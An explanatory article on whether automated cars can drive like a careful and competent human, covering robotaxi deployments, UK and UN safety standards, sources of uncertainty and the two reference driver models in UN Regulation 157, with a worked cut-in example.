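# Can an automated car drive like a careful human, and what would show that it does?

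## What an automated driving system decides, and what it cannot know

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving within set limits, without human supervision. Most people who have encountered one did so in a robotaxi, a car hailed by phone that arrives with nobody in the driver's seat.

At the end of 2026, the leading service in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It operates in 15 American cities (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, 2026). Earlier in the year it passed 500,000 paid rides a week, by the company's own count (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). By early November, Tesla offered rides without a safety monitor in seven cities in Texas and Florida (IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026). Some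 of those fleets are tiny, with five cars in Miami, and Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have human drivers (UA.News, *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*). China's largest operator is Baidu's Apollo Go, according to The Straits Times (*China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*). Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, and its cities include Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai (钛媒体, *小马智行三季报*). Riders in Dubai have been able to book driverless Apollo Go cars through Uber since August (Leggett, *Uber launches Baidu's fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai*, 2026). In London, Apollo Go's trial cars carry safety staff, and the target for public rides is 2027, if regulators agree (EconoTimes, *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London*, 2026).

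In June 2026, negotiators approved UN rules that would require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's summary, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet binding because governments have six months to object, starting from the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

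Such a standard raises the question of whether engineers can produce careful behaviour at all, especially when the system lacks an important fact about the road. It also raises the question of how anyone could tell if they had. A car may go a long time without a crash because it drives carefully, but also because its streets are easy or because other people keep out of its way.

### A van outside a school

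A car with an ADS might be travelling at 30 mph on a residential street just after school has let out. A delivery van stopped at the kerb ahead blocks the view of a stretch of pavement behind it.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce readings many times a second. Software turns these into a picture of the scene, such as a stationary van of a certain width, a cyclist coming the other way and a woman standing on the far pavement. The picture should also mark the area behind the van, where the sensors get no readings. This area is easy to miss because a list of detected objects doesn't include a child whom no sensor has detected. Planning software that works only from the list will treat the area as empty road.

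The software then predicts several possible movements for each road user over the next few seconds and assigns each movement a probability. The woman will probably stay where she is, but there is a smaller chance that she crosses.

The planning stage then compares the car's options, such as holding 30 mph and passing close to the van, slowing down and moving out, or stopping to let the cyclist through. It picks one path and speed, then repeats the process a fraction of a second later with new readings. Control, the last stage, converts the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure.

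The driving policy is the part of this chain that decides how the car should move, given its picture of the scene. This is mainly planning, but prediction is hard to separate from it because what the cyclist does depends partly on what the car does. Some developers don't separate the stages at all. According to the Straits Times article, Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving. One network then handles most of the steps from camera image to movement, including the choice about the van, and engineers have no list of objects to inspect unless somebody builds one in.

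That choice can determine whether the car stops in time. A car that travels at speed *v*, starts to brake after a delay *t* and then slows at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. If the delay is half a second and the braking is 5 metres per second squared, which is firm but less than good tyres can manage on a dry road, the car needs about 25 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 12 metres from 20 mph. If a child runs out 15 metres ahead, a car that had already slowed to 20 mph stops in time, while one that stayed at 30 mph is still doing about 22 mph when it reaches her.

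Both cars might have identical sensors and brakes, and both might react to the child equally fast. They differ in what the policy did before there was any child to react to. (A crash outside the school could also come from a sensing fault or a slow brake, and from the pavement these would all look much the same, which is one reason why crash reports alone say little about the policy.)

### The limits of the system

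UNECE, the UN commission that drafts international vehicle rules, defines an automated driving system (ADS) in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) as hardware and software that can perform "the entire Dynamic Driving Task" on a sustained basis. The task covers operational functions, such as steering and braking, and tactical ones, such as deciding when to change lane, but not choosing a route or destination.

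Engineers usually classify driving automation by the levels in SAE J3016, a document from the standards body SAE. At level 1, the system controls either steering or speed. At level 2, it controls both while a human supervises throughout. A level 3 system drives by itself but may require a human to take over. A level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over as long as it stays within its operating limits, and a level 5 system has no such limits. Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat are meant to be level 4.

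These limits are called the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers designed the system to drive. ISO (2023), the international standards organisation, has a specification for describing an ODD, which covers both static and changing conditions. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines an ODD for a feature of the system rather than for the car, so one vehicle might have a wide ODD for motorway driving and a narrow one for parking.

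An ODD is a legitimate way to make the problem smaller, since an operator whose system can't handle snow can exclude it. Any safety claim then applies only to particular roads in particular conditions. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway service in other states as well (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). This in effect removed freeways from the domain but kept city streets in it. But conditions can change while a car is driving. Rain turns into a flood, or a crew closes a lane overnight, and the system has to detect that it has left its domain using the same sensors and software that may not work in the new conditions.

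It should then reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot or should not continue. The standard example is a car stopped on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on. It is harder to decide whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane also qualifies, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a useful argument about this question.

SAE J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the failure, the ODD and the circumstances. Read literally, the standard makes the condition whatever the system can manage at the time. Any system that reliably halts, anywhere, would then always reach its minimal risk condition and count as level 4, leaving no systems at level 3. The Stanford essay therefore splits the term. The *attainable* condition is the best this system can do now. The *expected* condition is the best a working system could do,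 given the state of the road and of the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that would have shown whether the way to the shoulder was clear, stopping in the lane is attainable but falls short of the expected condition. The system has then failed, even if nobody could blame it for stopping.

This seems right, and it matters for evidence because an operator could truthfully report that all its stranded cars reached a minimal risk condition even if several of them were blocking a junction. The terms are also still changing. An amendment proposed at UNECE to the 2026 UN text would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

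### Why supervised systems need a different test

Many cars on sale have systems that can steer and hold the car's speed for long stretches while the driver watches. UNECE calls these driver control assistance systems and places them at level 2. A passenger may not be able to tell one from an ADS, but the regulation treats the two very differently. It accepts that an assistance system may fail to recognise some conditions and may be unable to follow every national traffic rule, because the driver is expected to stay involved and make up for both.

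Road performance therefore reflects the system and the driver together. If a supervised car passes the school a thousand times without incident, the system may have slowed for the van each time, or the driver may have touched the brake on forty of those mornings. An analyst cannot tell which from their combined crash rate. Nor can the analyst simply subtract the driver's contribution, because drivers behave differently depending on the system. UNECE warns that the better the assistance, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less closely they supervise. The regulation therefore requires the car to check for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, and to stop if the driver ignores its warnings, though it acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is paying attention.

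An automated driving system has to handle every situation "reasonably expected" within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in, with no further input from a driver. Miles driven with an attentive human at the wheel, including trials with safety staff, may help engineers find faults, but they are weak evidence of how the same software drives without one.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

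Back at the van, the system is short of information in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

Measurements are noisy. One lidar reading might put a van 20.3 metres away and the next 19.8. If the errors are independent, averaging four readings halves the typical error. Averaging helps much less when low sun or heavy rain shifts all the readings in the same direction, or when the van is moving so fast that the older readings are out of date.

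Objects can be hidden from a car's sensors, and engineers call the blocked region an occlusion. If a van blocks the sensors' view, averaging more readings will not show whether a child is behind it. The car can move out for a better angle, or it can slow down so that it can stop sooner if a child steps out.

An automated driving system cannot be sure what other people intend, even when they are in plain view. Its sensors may locate a woman on the far pavement to within a few centimetres, but that does not show whether she will cross. She may not have decided, or she may be waiting to see whether the car slows, in which case the system's prediction of what she will do has to include its own next action.

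A system may also face situations unlike any it encountered in development. For example, the van driver might have climbed out to wave traffic onto the pavement around a burst water main. The system might detect every object there correctly and still be unable to work out what to do.

Novelty can be only part of the explanation for Waymo's troubles in November 2026. On the 5th, three of its cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them, as Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company then filed two recalls, one on closed freeway lanes and one on junctions where a person directs the traffic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May over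 construction zones, so its engineers knew this category well by November. But each set of cones is laid out a little differently, so a system can have encountered hundreds of closures and still misread the next.

### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish uncertainty due to chance in the world (*aleatoric*) from uncertainty due to the system's limited knowledge (*epistemic*). If 30 out of 100 people in the woman's position would cross, and nothing observable separates them from the rest, then 0.3 is the best available estimate of the probability that she will cross, and more training data will not improve it. If the system's estimate is poor because its training included few school streets, more data from such streets would help.

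The hidden child fits neither description neatly. She is either there or not as the car approaches, so the uncertainty comes from missing information rather than chance. Further training could improve the estimate of how often children stand behind vans, but only another look can show whether one is there now. Any gap in a system's knowledge should therefore be examined to see whether learning could close it beforehand or whether the car has to close it while driving, by slowing, waiting or changing its view.

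Engineers can estimate part of the system's ignorance by training several networks separately and comparing their outputs. Suppose five networks each give a probability *p* that the woman will cross. The average is 0.3 if all five give 0.3, and also if they give 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so a planner that receives only the average will treat the two cases alike. The variance of the forecast is 0.21 in both. When the networks agree, all of it comes from the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which represents chance. When they disagree, that average is only about 0.09, and the remaining 0.12 comes from the disagreement, a sign that the networks are extrapolating. A careful policy would presumably slow the car more when the networks disagree, or at least would not ignore the disagreement.

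The method can fail in unfamiliar scenes, where it would be most useful, because networks with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes. All five may return 0.02 for a scene unlike any in their training data, and the measured ignorance will be close to zero.

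## How careful and competent driving is defined, and how average drivers fall short of it

Great Britain set its benchmark in law before it had driverless cars in service on any scale. The Automated Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with the vehicles than without them.

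The phrase "competent and careful" comes from the law on human drivers. In Britain, driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver is careless driving, and driving far below it is dangerous driving. The UK government (2022) proposed the same standard for self-driving software, arguing that the law should expect as much of a machine as it already does of a person. Of those who responded to that consultation, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Ministers kept the standard and wrote it into clause 2 of the Bill, according to the UK government's *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation*.

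The careful and competent standard does not apply to automated driving systems in quite the same way as to human drivers. A court applies it to one driver after one incident, when the facts are known, while a minister who authorises an automated driving system has to decide beforehand whether thousands of cars will meet it in situations that haven't arisen yet.

For human drivers, careful and competent driving is the minimum that the law tolerates, and many people fall below it in an ordinary week by speeding or glancing at a phone. The phrase describes a way of driving more than a class of people, which makes the standard hard to measure, because crash statistics don't separate the miles people drove carefully from the rest.

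### The ten draft principles

The draft statement appeared in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper. Under it, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks;
2. stay under control at all times, even when something unexpected happens;
3. predict and detect hazards, and act on them early;
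4. adapt its driving to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate rise in risk for any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. detect and respond to instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
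10. suit the territory where it operates.

The duty to act early on hazards covers the van outside the school, but the draft gives no speed for passing it. Under the item about territory, any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places, and its data should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and obedient to traffic rules, so an operator could not meet the requirement by showing that its cars drive better than the average motorist in Arizona.

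The department left other parts of the regime to cover cyber security, the explainability of the system's decisions, and the moment when a car hands control back to a person.

These principles are still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to lay a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the date for the full regulatory framework.

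### The standard in the UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals and covers cars, buses and lorries. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate treaty and takes effect only through each member's domestic rules. Its draft included the same competent-and-careful standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

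Regulation 185 is still in its six-month objection period. Under the formal notice from the United Nations, it counts as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month from June, but the notice is the better authority.)

Regulation 185 requires an automated driving system to be no less safe than a competent and careful human, but only "as a general concept". There is no single pass mark, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out, and the manufacturer uses evidence to argue that its system meets the requirement. Under guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026 and UNECE circulated, the manufacturer would explain how it had determined what a competent and careful driver does, allowing for national differences. It could use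 a reference driver, such as a computer model of an attentive human, or work from a list of behaviours. A later draft at UNECE added that manufacturers may combine approaches and that no single approach is presumed better. The full guidance document went to the UNECE forum's session of 16–20 November.

Under that draft, two manufacturers could both win approval with quite different imaginary drivers in mind. An approval authority would still review each choice, but the assessment rules also have gaps. In a 30 September paper listed by UNECE, British officials identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology, which seems about right.

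### Three standards the Law Commissions considered

The British standard had rivals. In 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, completed a four-year review of automated vehicles. They had consulted on three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident;
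- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. Beyond that they disagreed, and the Commissions recommended that the minister decide.

The three standards can give different verdicts on the same driver. Imagine a woman who brakes hard for shadows and plastic bags. Cars run into the back of hers, and each time the insurers blame the driver behind. She has never caused a fault accident, but no examiner would call her competent. Now imagine a man who has driven attentively for thirty years and then misjudges one gap and clips a cyclist. Most people would still call him careful and competent, though he has caused a fault accident. (A large fleet covers more miles in a week than he has in his life, so sooner or later it will cause one too. Read literally, the no-fault standard is one that no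 fleet could go on meeting.)

Being safer than the average driver is not a high bar, because a few dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate well above that of most drivers. Suppose that 90 drivers out of 100 each crash once per million miles, while the other ten, who drink or speed, each crash eleven times per million. If they all drive the same distance, the average is two crashes per million miles. A system that crashes 1.5 times per million miles would have a crash rate 25% below the average but 50% above that of the 90 careful drivers.

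A driver can also meet the standard of careful driving but crash more often than average. A conscientious courier who drives all day in a crowded city centre, for example, may well have more collisions per mile than a mediocre driver on quiet roads.

There is still a decent argument for the average standard. If a system with 1.5 crashes per million miles replaces driving that averages two, fewer people crash, and waiting for a better system means more injuries in the meantime. But this depends on whose driving the system replaces. The automated car is much safer for a passenger who would otherwise have driven home drunk, but not for one who would have taken a taxi with a sober driver.

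A net reduction in deaths can also hide an increase for one group. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues against letting the net figure settle whether a vehicle is safe enough. A fleet might prevent ten deaths among car occupants but cause three among pedestrians. It would save seven lives on net, but the pedestrians would have a fair complaint. A simple comparison with the average would miss this problem, but the draft British principle against a disproportionate rise in risk for any group would catch it.

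### Why the government chose to judge behaviour

The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance on a par with some top percentage of them. It decided against one, mainly because British trials are small and cover few places, and officials don't expect them to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A human benchmark would also be hard to choose, since risk varies by type of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Collision figures also would not be available by the day of the minister's decision.

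These are good reasons against a numerical entry test, but much weaker ones against a numerical check once a fleet has covered enough miles. The Act's second aim is to make roads safer than they would otherwise have been, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify that without figures. The minister has to report on the fleet's performance every year, so those reports will presumably include human crash benchmarks.

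The department proposes to authorise vehicles by judging how they behave. When it asked people to describe careful and competent driving, most described behaviour, and their answers fell into five categories: control of the vehicle, hazards, traffic rules, dealings with other road users, and adapting to conditions. The department reasons that if vehicles show these behaviours, they will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers, and road safety will improve. This is a hypothesis, since a system might do everything a good driver visibly does and still have a fault that appears once in a million miles.

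It is also unclear what counts as equivalent behaviour when the machine's abilities differ from a person's. Some respondents thought automated vehicles should have a shorter perception-response time than the 1.6 seconds that, by their account, courts consider reasonable for a human. A man who passes the school van at 20 mph, takes 1.6 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 22 metres. An automated car that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard can stop in the same distance from about 28 mph.

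The automated car at 28 mph therefore stops in the same distance as the careful man at 20 mph. But if the child steps out only 10 metres ahead, the man hits her at 20 mph, before he has touched the brake. The automated car has time to slow a little, but still hits her at about 25 mph. Its faster reaction improves safety only if the driving policy also keeps the speed down, and a list of behaviours that includes "act early on hazards" doesn't specify how low the speed should be.

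### Too low, or too vague

A 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Seven came from developers or manufacturers and none from academia, according to the Department for Transport's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026).

A number of respondents thought the standard was too low. They argued that driving carefully and competently isn't especially hard for a human, and that setting the bar there suggests the government accepts the current number of deaths and serious injuries. They thought machines that detect more than people do and never get distracted should do better. Some compared the standard with those in rail and aviation, where safety faces stricter scrutiny. The consulting firm DG Cities had also found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support.

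The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that requirements beyond the UN's would slow authorisation and so postpone the safety benefits. Delay would postpone those benefits only if the first vehicles are safer than the driving they replace, which authorisation is supposed to test. The department also reports that many of the behaviours respondents listed for a higher standard were the same ones they listed for careful and competent driving. If so, choosing one label over the other does little to set the level of the standard, which will depend on how strictly an assessor marks each behaviour.

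A few respondents observed that case law contains no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, and therefore none for careful and competent driving. Courts can manage without one because they always have a specific incident to judge. An engineer who has to choose how fast a car should pass any parked van needs something more exact. One proposal was the "speed, space, surprise, consequence" model, which offers measurable criteria for things such as how a vehicle manages its speed as conditions change.

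Respondents also pointed out that, however the standard is worded, human drivers vary, while an automated system may handle a particular situation wrongly every time it arises. An error that an examiner might forgive in one driver would then be repeated by every car in the fleet.

Asking for more caution also has risks. One respondent feared that an overly cautious car would provoke people stuck behind it to drive aggressively, and the example of the woman who brakes for plastic bags suggests that this worry has some basis.

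### What members of the public took the phrase to mean

The Department for Transport paid DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research to explore the standard of careful and competent driving with the public. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues reported the results in the department's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). They ran six workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle, to cover urban, suburban and rural roads. Participants questioned an expert, sorted cards describing road scenarios, worked through an imagined trip to hospital, and sorted the kinds of evidence a developer might offer. They also filled in surveys before and after the workshops.

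Participants found "careful and competent" ambiguous, but broadly accepted it once they understood from an explanation that it meant a higher standard than average driving. Many of the drivers thought most people already drive this way. Many of the non-drivers disagreed and said they feel unsafe on the road. Participants in rural areas talked about speed and poor visibility, while those in towns talked more about pedestrians.

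Study participants presented with road incidents often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. This standard is much stricter than the criminal law's, so an operator whose cars met the legal standard could still lose the public's confidence after a crash that no reasonable driver would have prevented.

Participants most trusted independent certification and data on real-world outcomes. They distrusted information directly from manufacturers and didn't want developers to set their own standards. They may be reluctant to accept the UN's draft guidance, under which the manufacturer explains its own conception of a careful driver, even with an authority checking the explanation.

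Six workshops can show what people mean by a phrase but not how common each meaning is, and the researchers recommended a nationally representative survey. Their other main recommendation, which is more contentious, is for criteria that equate the benchmark with "only the standard of the very best drivers". Yet in 2022 the government justified the benchmark as what the law expects of every driver. A standard that only the best drivers can meet is much higher than one that everybody must meet, and the draft principles don't specify which an assessor should use.

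### Borrowing from driving examiners

Two authorities have drawn on driving examiners' standards to decide how automated vehicles should drive. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is working on an assessment for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane. RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone proficient enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the driving test, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. The agencies intend to use these competencies first on applications for commercial pilots and expect them to support full authorisation later.

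The Dutch definition sets the required level of driving by reference to an identifiable group of people who drive well above average. The British framework lists what to assess, but it would need a stricter pass mark than the one for learners, because newly qualified drivers are not especially safe. Respondents to the call for evidence cited a department study which found that new drivers become significantly safer in the months after they pass their test.

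An examiner can notice things that crash records miss, such as a hesitant merge or a car that sits too close to a cyclist. A 40-minute test works for a human because the examiner can safely assume, for example, that a person who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a costume. The examiner can't safely assume this about software, so a pass is evidence of how it handles the situations that came up in the test, but weaker evidence of how it handles others.

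In *Being good (at driving)* (2025), Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, examine good driving in terms of what other people on the road can expect of a vehicle, whether a human or an ADS is driving it. This approach is sensible because predictability is a large part of safety. But what people expect a car to do can differ from what they think it ought to do. On many roads, drivers expect the car in front to exceed the speed limit a little, and an ADS that obeys the limit will surprise some of them.

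### Who is in the average

The department's description of average drivers includes people who have the skill to drive competently but are not always careful, and people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. These drivers account for a large share of the worst crashes. In the United States in 2023, about 30% of road deaths were in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver, 29% in crashes with a speeding driver and 8% in crashes that involved distraction, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Drunk drivers often speed, so the groups overlap and the percentages can't be added together. The figure for distraction is probably too low, because police often can't establish it after a crash. In Great Britain, the transport department estimates that about 16% of road deaths in 2023 were in collisions with a driver over the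 alcohol limit.

Suppose that impaired drivers cover 1% of American miles, a figure guessed here for illustration. The other 99% of miles then produce 70% of the deaths, so the death rate for sober driving is about 71% of the average. A system's death rate would have to be about 29% below the average to match that of sober drivers, and lower still to match that of sober drivers who are also attentive and within the speed limit.

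The average also includes beginners. Respondents to the call for evidence cited government data in which drivers aged 17 to 24 are involved in 20% of collisions, and men under 24 are four times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as drivers aged 25 or over.

### Skill and care

The evidence suggests that drivers differ on at least two scales, vehicle-handling skill and care, rather than on one that runs from average through careful to expert. Vehicle-handling skill is the ability to make a car do what the driver wants, up to the limits of its grip. Care is mostly a matter of avoiding the need for that skill, through choices about speed, distance and attention.

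Williams and O'Neill (1974) compared the public-road records of licensed race drivers with those of ordinary motorists. The racers had more crashes and more speeding violations, even though few people handle a car better. This is strong evidence against the idea that better handling is enough to make a driver safe. It doesn't show that skill causes crashes, because people who take up racing probably like speed to begin with and may drive more miles. Some respondents to the British call for evidence similarly said that greater competence can lead to over-confidence and riskier manoeuvres.

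Research on hazard perception suggests that anticipating hazards helps drivers avoid crashes. In a typical test, candidates watch video filmed from a driver's seat and respond as soon as they notice a hazard developing, with earlier responses scoring higher. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) followed drivers who took such a test for their licence in Queensland, and those who failed were about 25% more likely to crash while driving in the following year. The effect is modest and only a correlation, but the test involves no driving and measures anticipation alone.

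An ADS can handle a car very well, reacting faster than a person and controlling the brakes precisely, and still drive without care, like the car that held 30 mph past the school van.

### What the "human error" figure shows

According to the consultation paper, human error was a contributory factor in 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. Arguments for automation often start from figures like this, but it does not follow that removing the human driver would prevent 88% of collisions.

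A count of collisions in which driver error was a contributory factor doesn't show that driver error alone caused them. A collision may involve a driver's mistake, a badly designed junction and a wet road, and fixing the junction or the road might also have prevented it. Britain's road safety strategy starts from the premise that human error is inevitable and that roads and vehicles should protect people from its consequences.

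Crash records also leave out the crashes that human drivers prevented by reading a gesture or guessing that a child would follow a ball. An automated system has to prevent these crashes too, and it makes errors of its own. If it eliminated half of the collisions caused by human error, or 44 of every 100 collisions overall, but added 20 of a new kind, the total would fall by 24%. The department concedes that automated vehicles may introduce different risks and that it is unrealistic to expect zero collisions.

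In an NHTSA survey of American crashes, investigators identified the last failure in the chain of events before each crash and assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases. Singh (2015), who reported the result, cautioned that this last failure should not be read as the cause of the crash.

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined more than 5,000 American crashes and estimated that automated cars would prevent about a third of them by perceiving the road perfectly and eliminating drunk and drowsy driving. Many of the others resulted from drivers' decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. An automated car with perfect perception could still be designed to take the same risks, and it will avoid those crashes only if its designers put caution ahead of the passenger's wish to arrive sooner.

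## Computer models of an attentive driver

An older UN regulation, No. 157, already contains two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. It covers automated lane keeping systems on motorways and similar roads. The regulation dates from June 2020, came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020).

The regulation specifies some cut-ins that a system must always avoid. One criterion is the minimum time for which the other car's sideways movement has been visible. For situations the regulation doesn't specify, the original text, in Lexploria's copy, requires the system to reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human could. An annex explains how to work out what such a human could do.

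An engineer describes a traffic conflict in numbers, such as each car's speed, the gap between the cars and how fast one moves into the other's lane. A simulation then runs the conflict with a reference driver model in place of the automated car. If the modelled driver avoids a crash, the conflict counts as preventable and the automated system has to avoid a crash too. Otherwise, it counts as unpreventable and the system is excused, though under UNECE's annex automated cars should avoid some of these crashes as well. The engineer repeats this for thousands of combinations of speeds, gaps and other values to find the boundary between preventable and unpreventable conflicts.

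The method is attractive because it can assess an automated car before a fleet has driven anywhere. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a car would need to drive 6.62 billion test kilometres to show that it was about twice as good as German drivers at avoiding fatal accidents. But the assessment is only as good as the driver model, and the regulation offers two models that behave quite differently.

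### A driver with fixed delays

Japanese experts developed the older model, and its parameters came from emergency stops performed by trained drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* that the regulation does not include reasons for the values. The Japanese car makers' association has published some background.

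Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the model ignores a neighbouring car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane. The modelled driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver never steers, and brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below two seconds. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, and stays there.

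### The Fuzzy Safety Model

In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre objected to models in which the driver either does nothing or brakes as hard as possible. They argued that defensive drivers slow down gently when they anticipate trouble, and so often avoid the emergency. The regulation now includes their Fuzzy Safety Model as its other driver model.

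In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value anywhere from 0 to 1. For a cut-in, the model first checks whether the other car is ahead, slower and moving sideways fast enough to enter the automated car's path before the automated car passes. If so, the model calculates two risk scores.

The *proactive* score shows whether the automated car could stop safely if the other car suddenly braked to a halt. If the automated car travels at *v* and the other at *u*, in metres per second, the model calculates two distances:

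- safe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/8 − *u*²/14 + 2
- unsafe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/12 − *u*²/14

The 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds. The 8 and 12 are twice the automated car's comfortable and maximum braking rates of 4 and 6 metres per second squared, and the 14 is twice the other car's assumed maximum of 7. The model subtracts two metres from the actual gap, to leave some room at a standstill, and compares the result with the safe and unsafe distances. The score is 0 above the safe distance, 1 below the unsafe distance, and changes linearly in between.

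The *critical* score assumes instead that the other car keeps its speed, and shows whether the automated car can slow to match it in time. If the automated car has been holding a steady speed, the safe distance is 0.75(*v* − *u*) + (*v* − *u*)²/8, and the unsafe distance is given by the same formula with 12 in place of 8.

When the critical score is zero, the model brakes at 4 metres per second squared multiplied by the proactive score. When the critical score is above zero, braking increases from 4 to 6 metres per second squared as the critical score rises from 0 to 1.

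| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the reaction | Other car more than 0.375 m from its lane centre | Predicted conflict and a risk score above zero |
| Time before braking | 0.4 s + 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Further condition | Time to collision below 2 s | None |
| Strongest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Rate at which braking builds | 12.65 m/s³ | 12.65 m/s³ |

The Fuzzy Safety Model's parameters are still in use. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) implements it with the same values.

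### A worked cut-in

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second, about 56 mph. In the next lane, another car is travelling at 15 metres per second, with its rear bumper 22 metres ahead of the automated car's front bumper. The other car starts to move into the automated car's lane at a steady 1.5 metres per second sideways and keeps its forward speed. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.8 metres wide, it begins to block the automated car's path after about 1.1 seconds. Until the automated car brakes, the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second.

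Under the fixed-delay model, the other car leaves its wandering zone after 0.25 seconds, and the modelled driver starts to brake at 1.4 seconds, when the gap is 8 metres. Matching the slower car's speed takes about 9.5 metres, including the distance closed while braking builds up. The modelled driver therefore hits the other car at a relative speed of about 11 mph, and the conflict counts as unpreventable.

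Under the Fuzzy Safety Model, the proactive distances are about 83 metres (safe) and 55 metres (unsafe). The gap is far below both, so the proactive score is 1. The critical distances are 20 and 15.8 metres, so the critical score is still zero when the other car begins to move. The modelled driver starts braking at 0.75 seconds, with 14.5 metres left. Even if the driver never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, it would match the slower car's speed with about 40 centimetres to spare, so the same conflict is preventable under this model. The model also allows harder braking as the gap closes.

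The fixed-delay driver crashes despite braking almost twice as hard as the other modelled driver, who starts braking 0.65 seconds earlier and avoids the collision. Wang and colleagues interpret "careful" as recognising risk in time and "competent" as driving skill in a critical situation. By those definitions, the fixed-delay driver is competent enough here but not careful enough. An automated car that crashed in this cut-in would be excused under the fixed-delay model but faulted under the other, and the annex says only that guidance "can be taken" from the two models.

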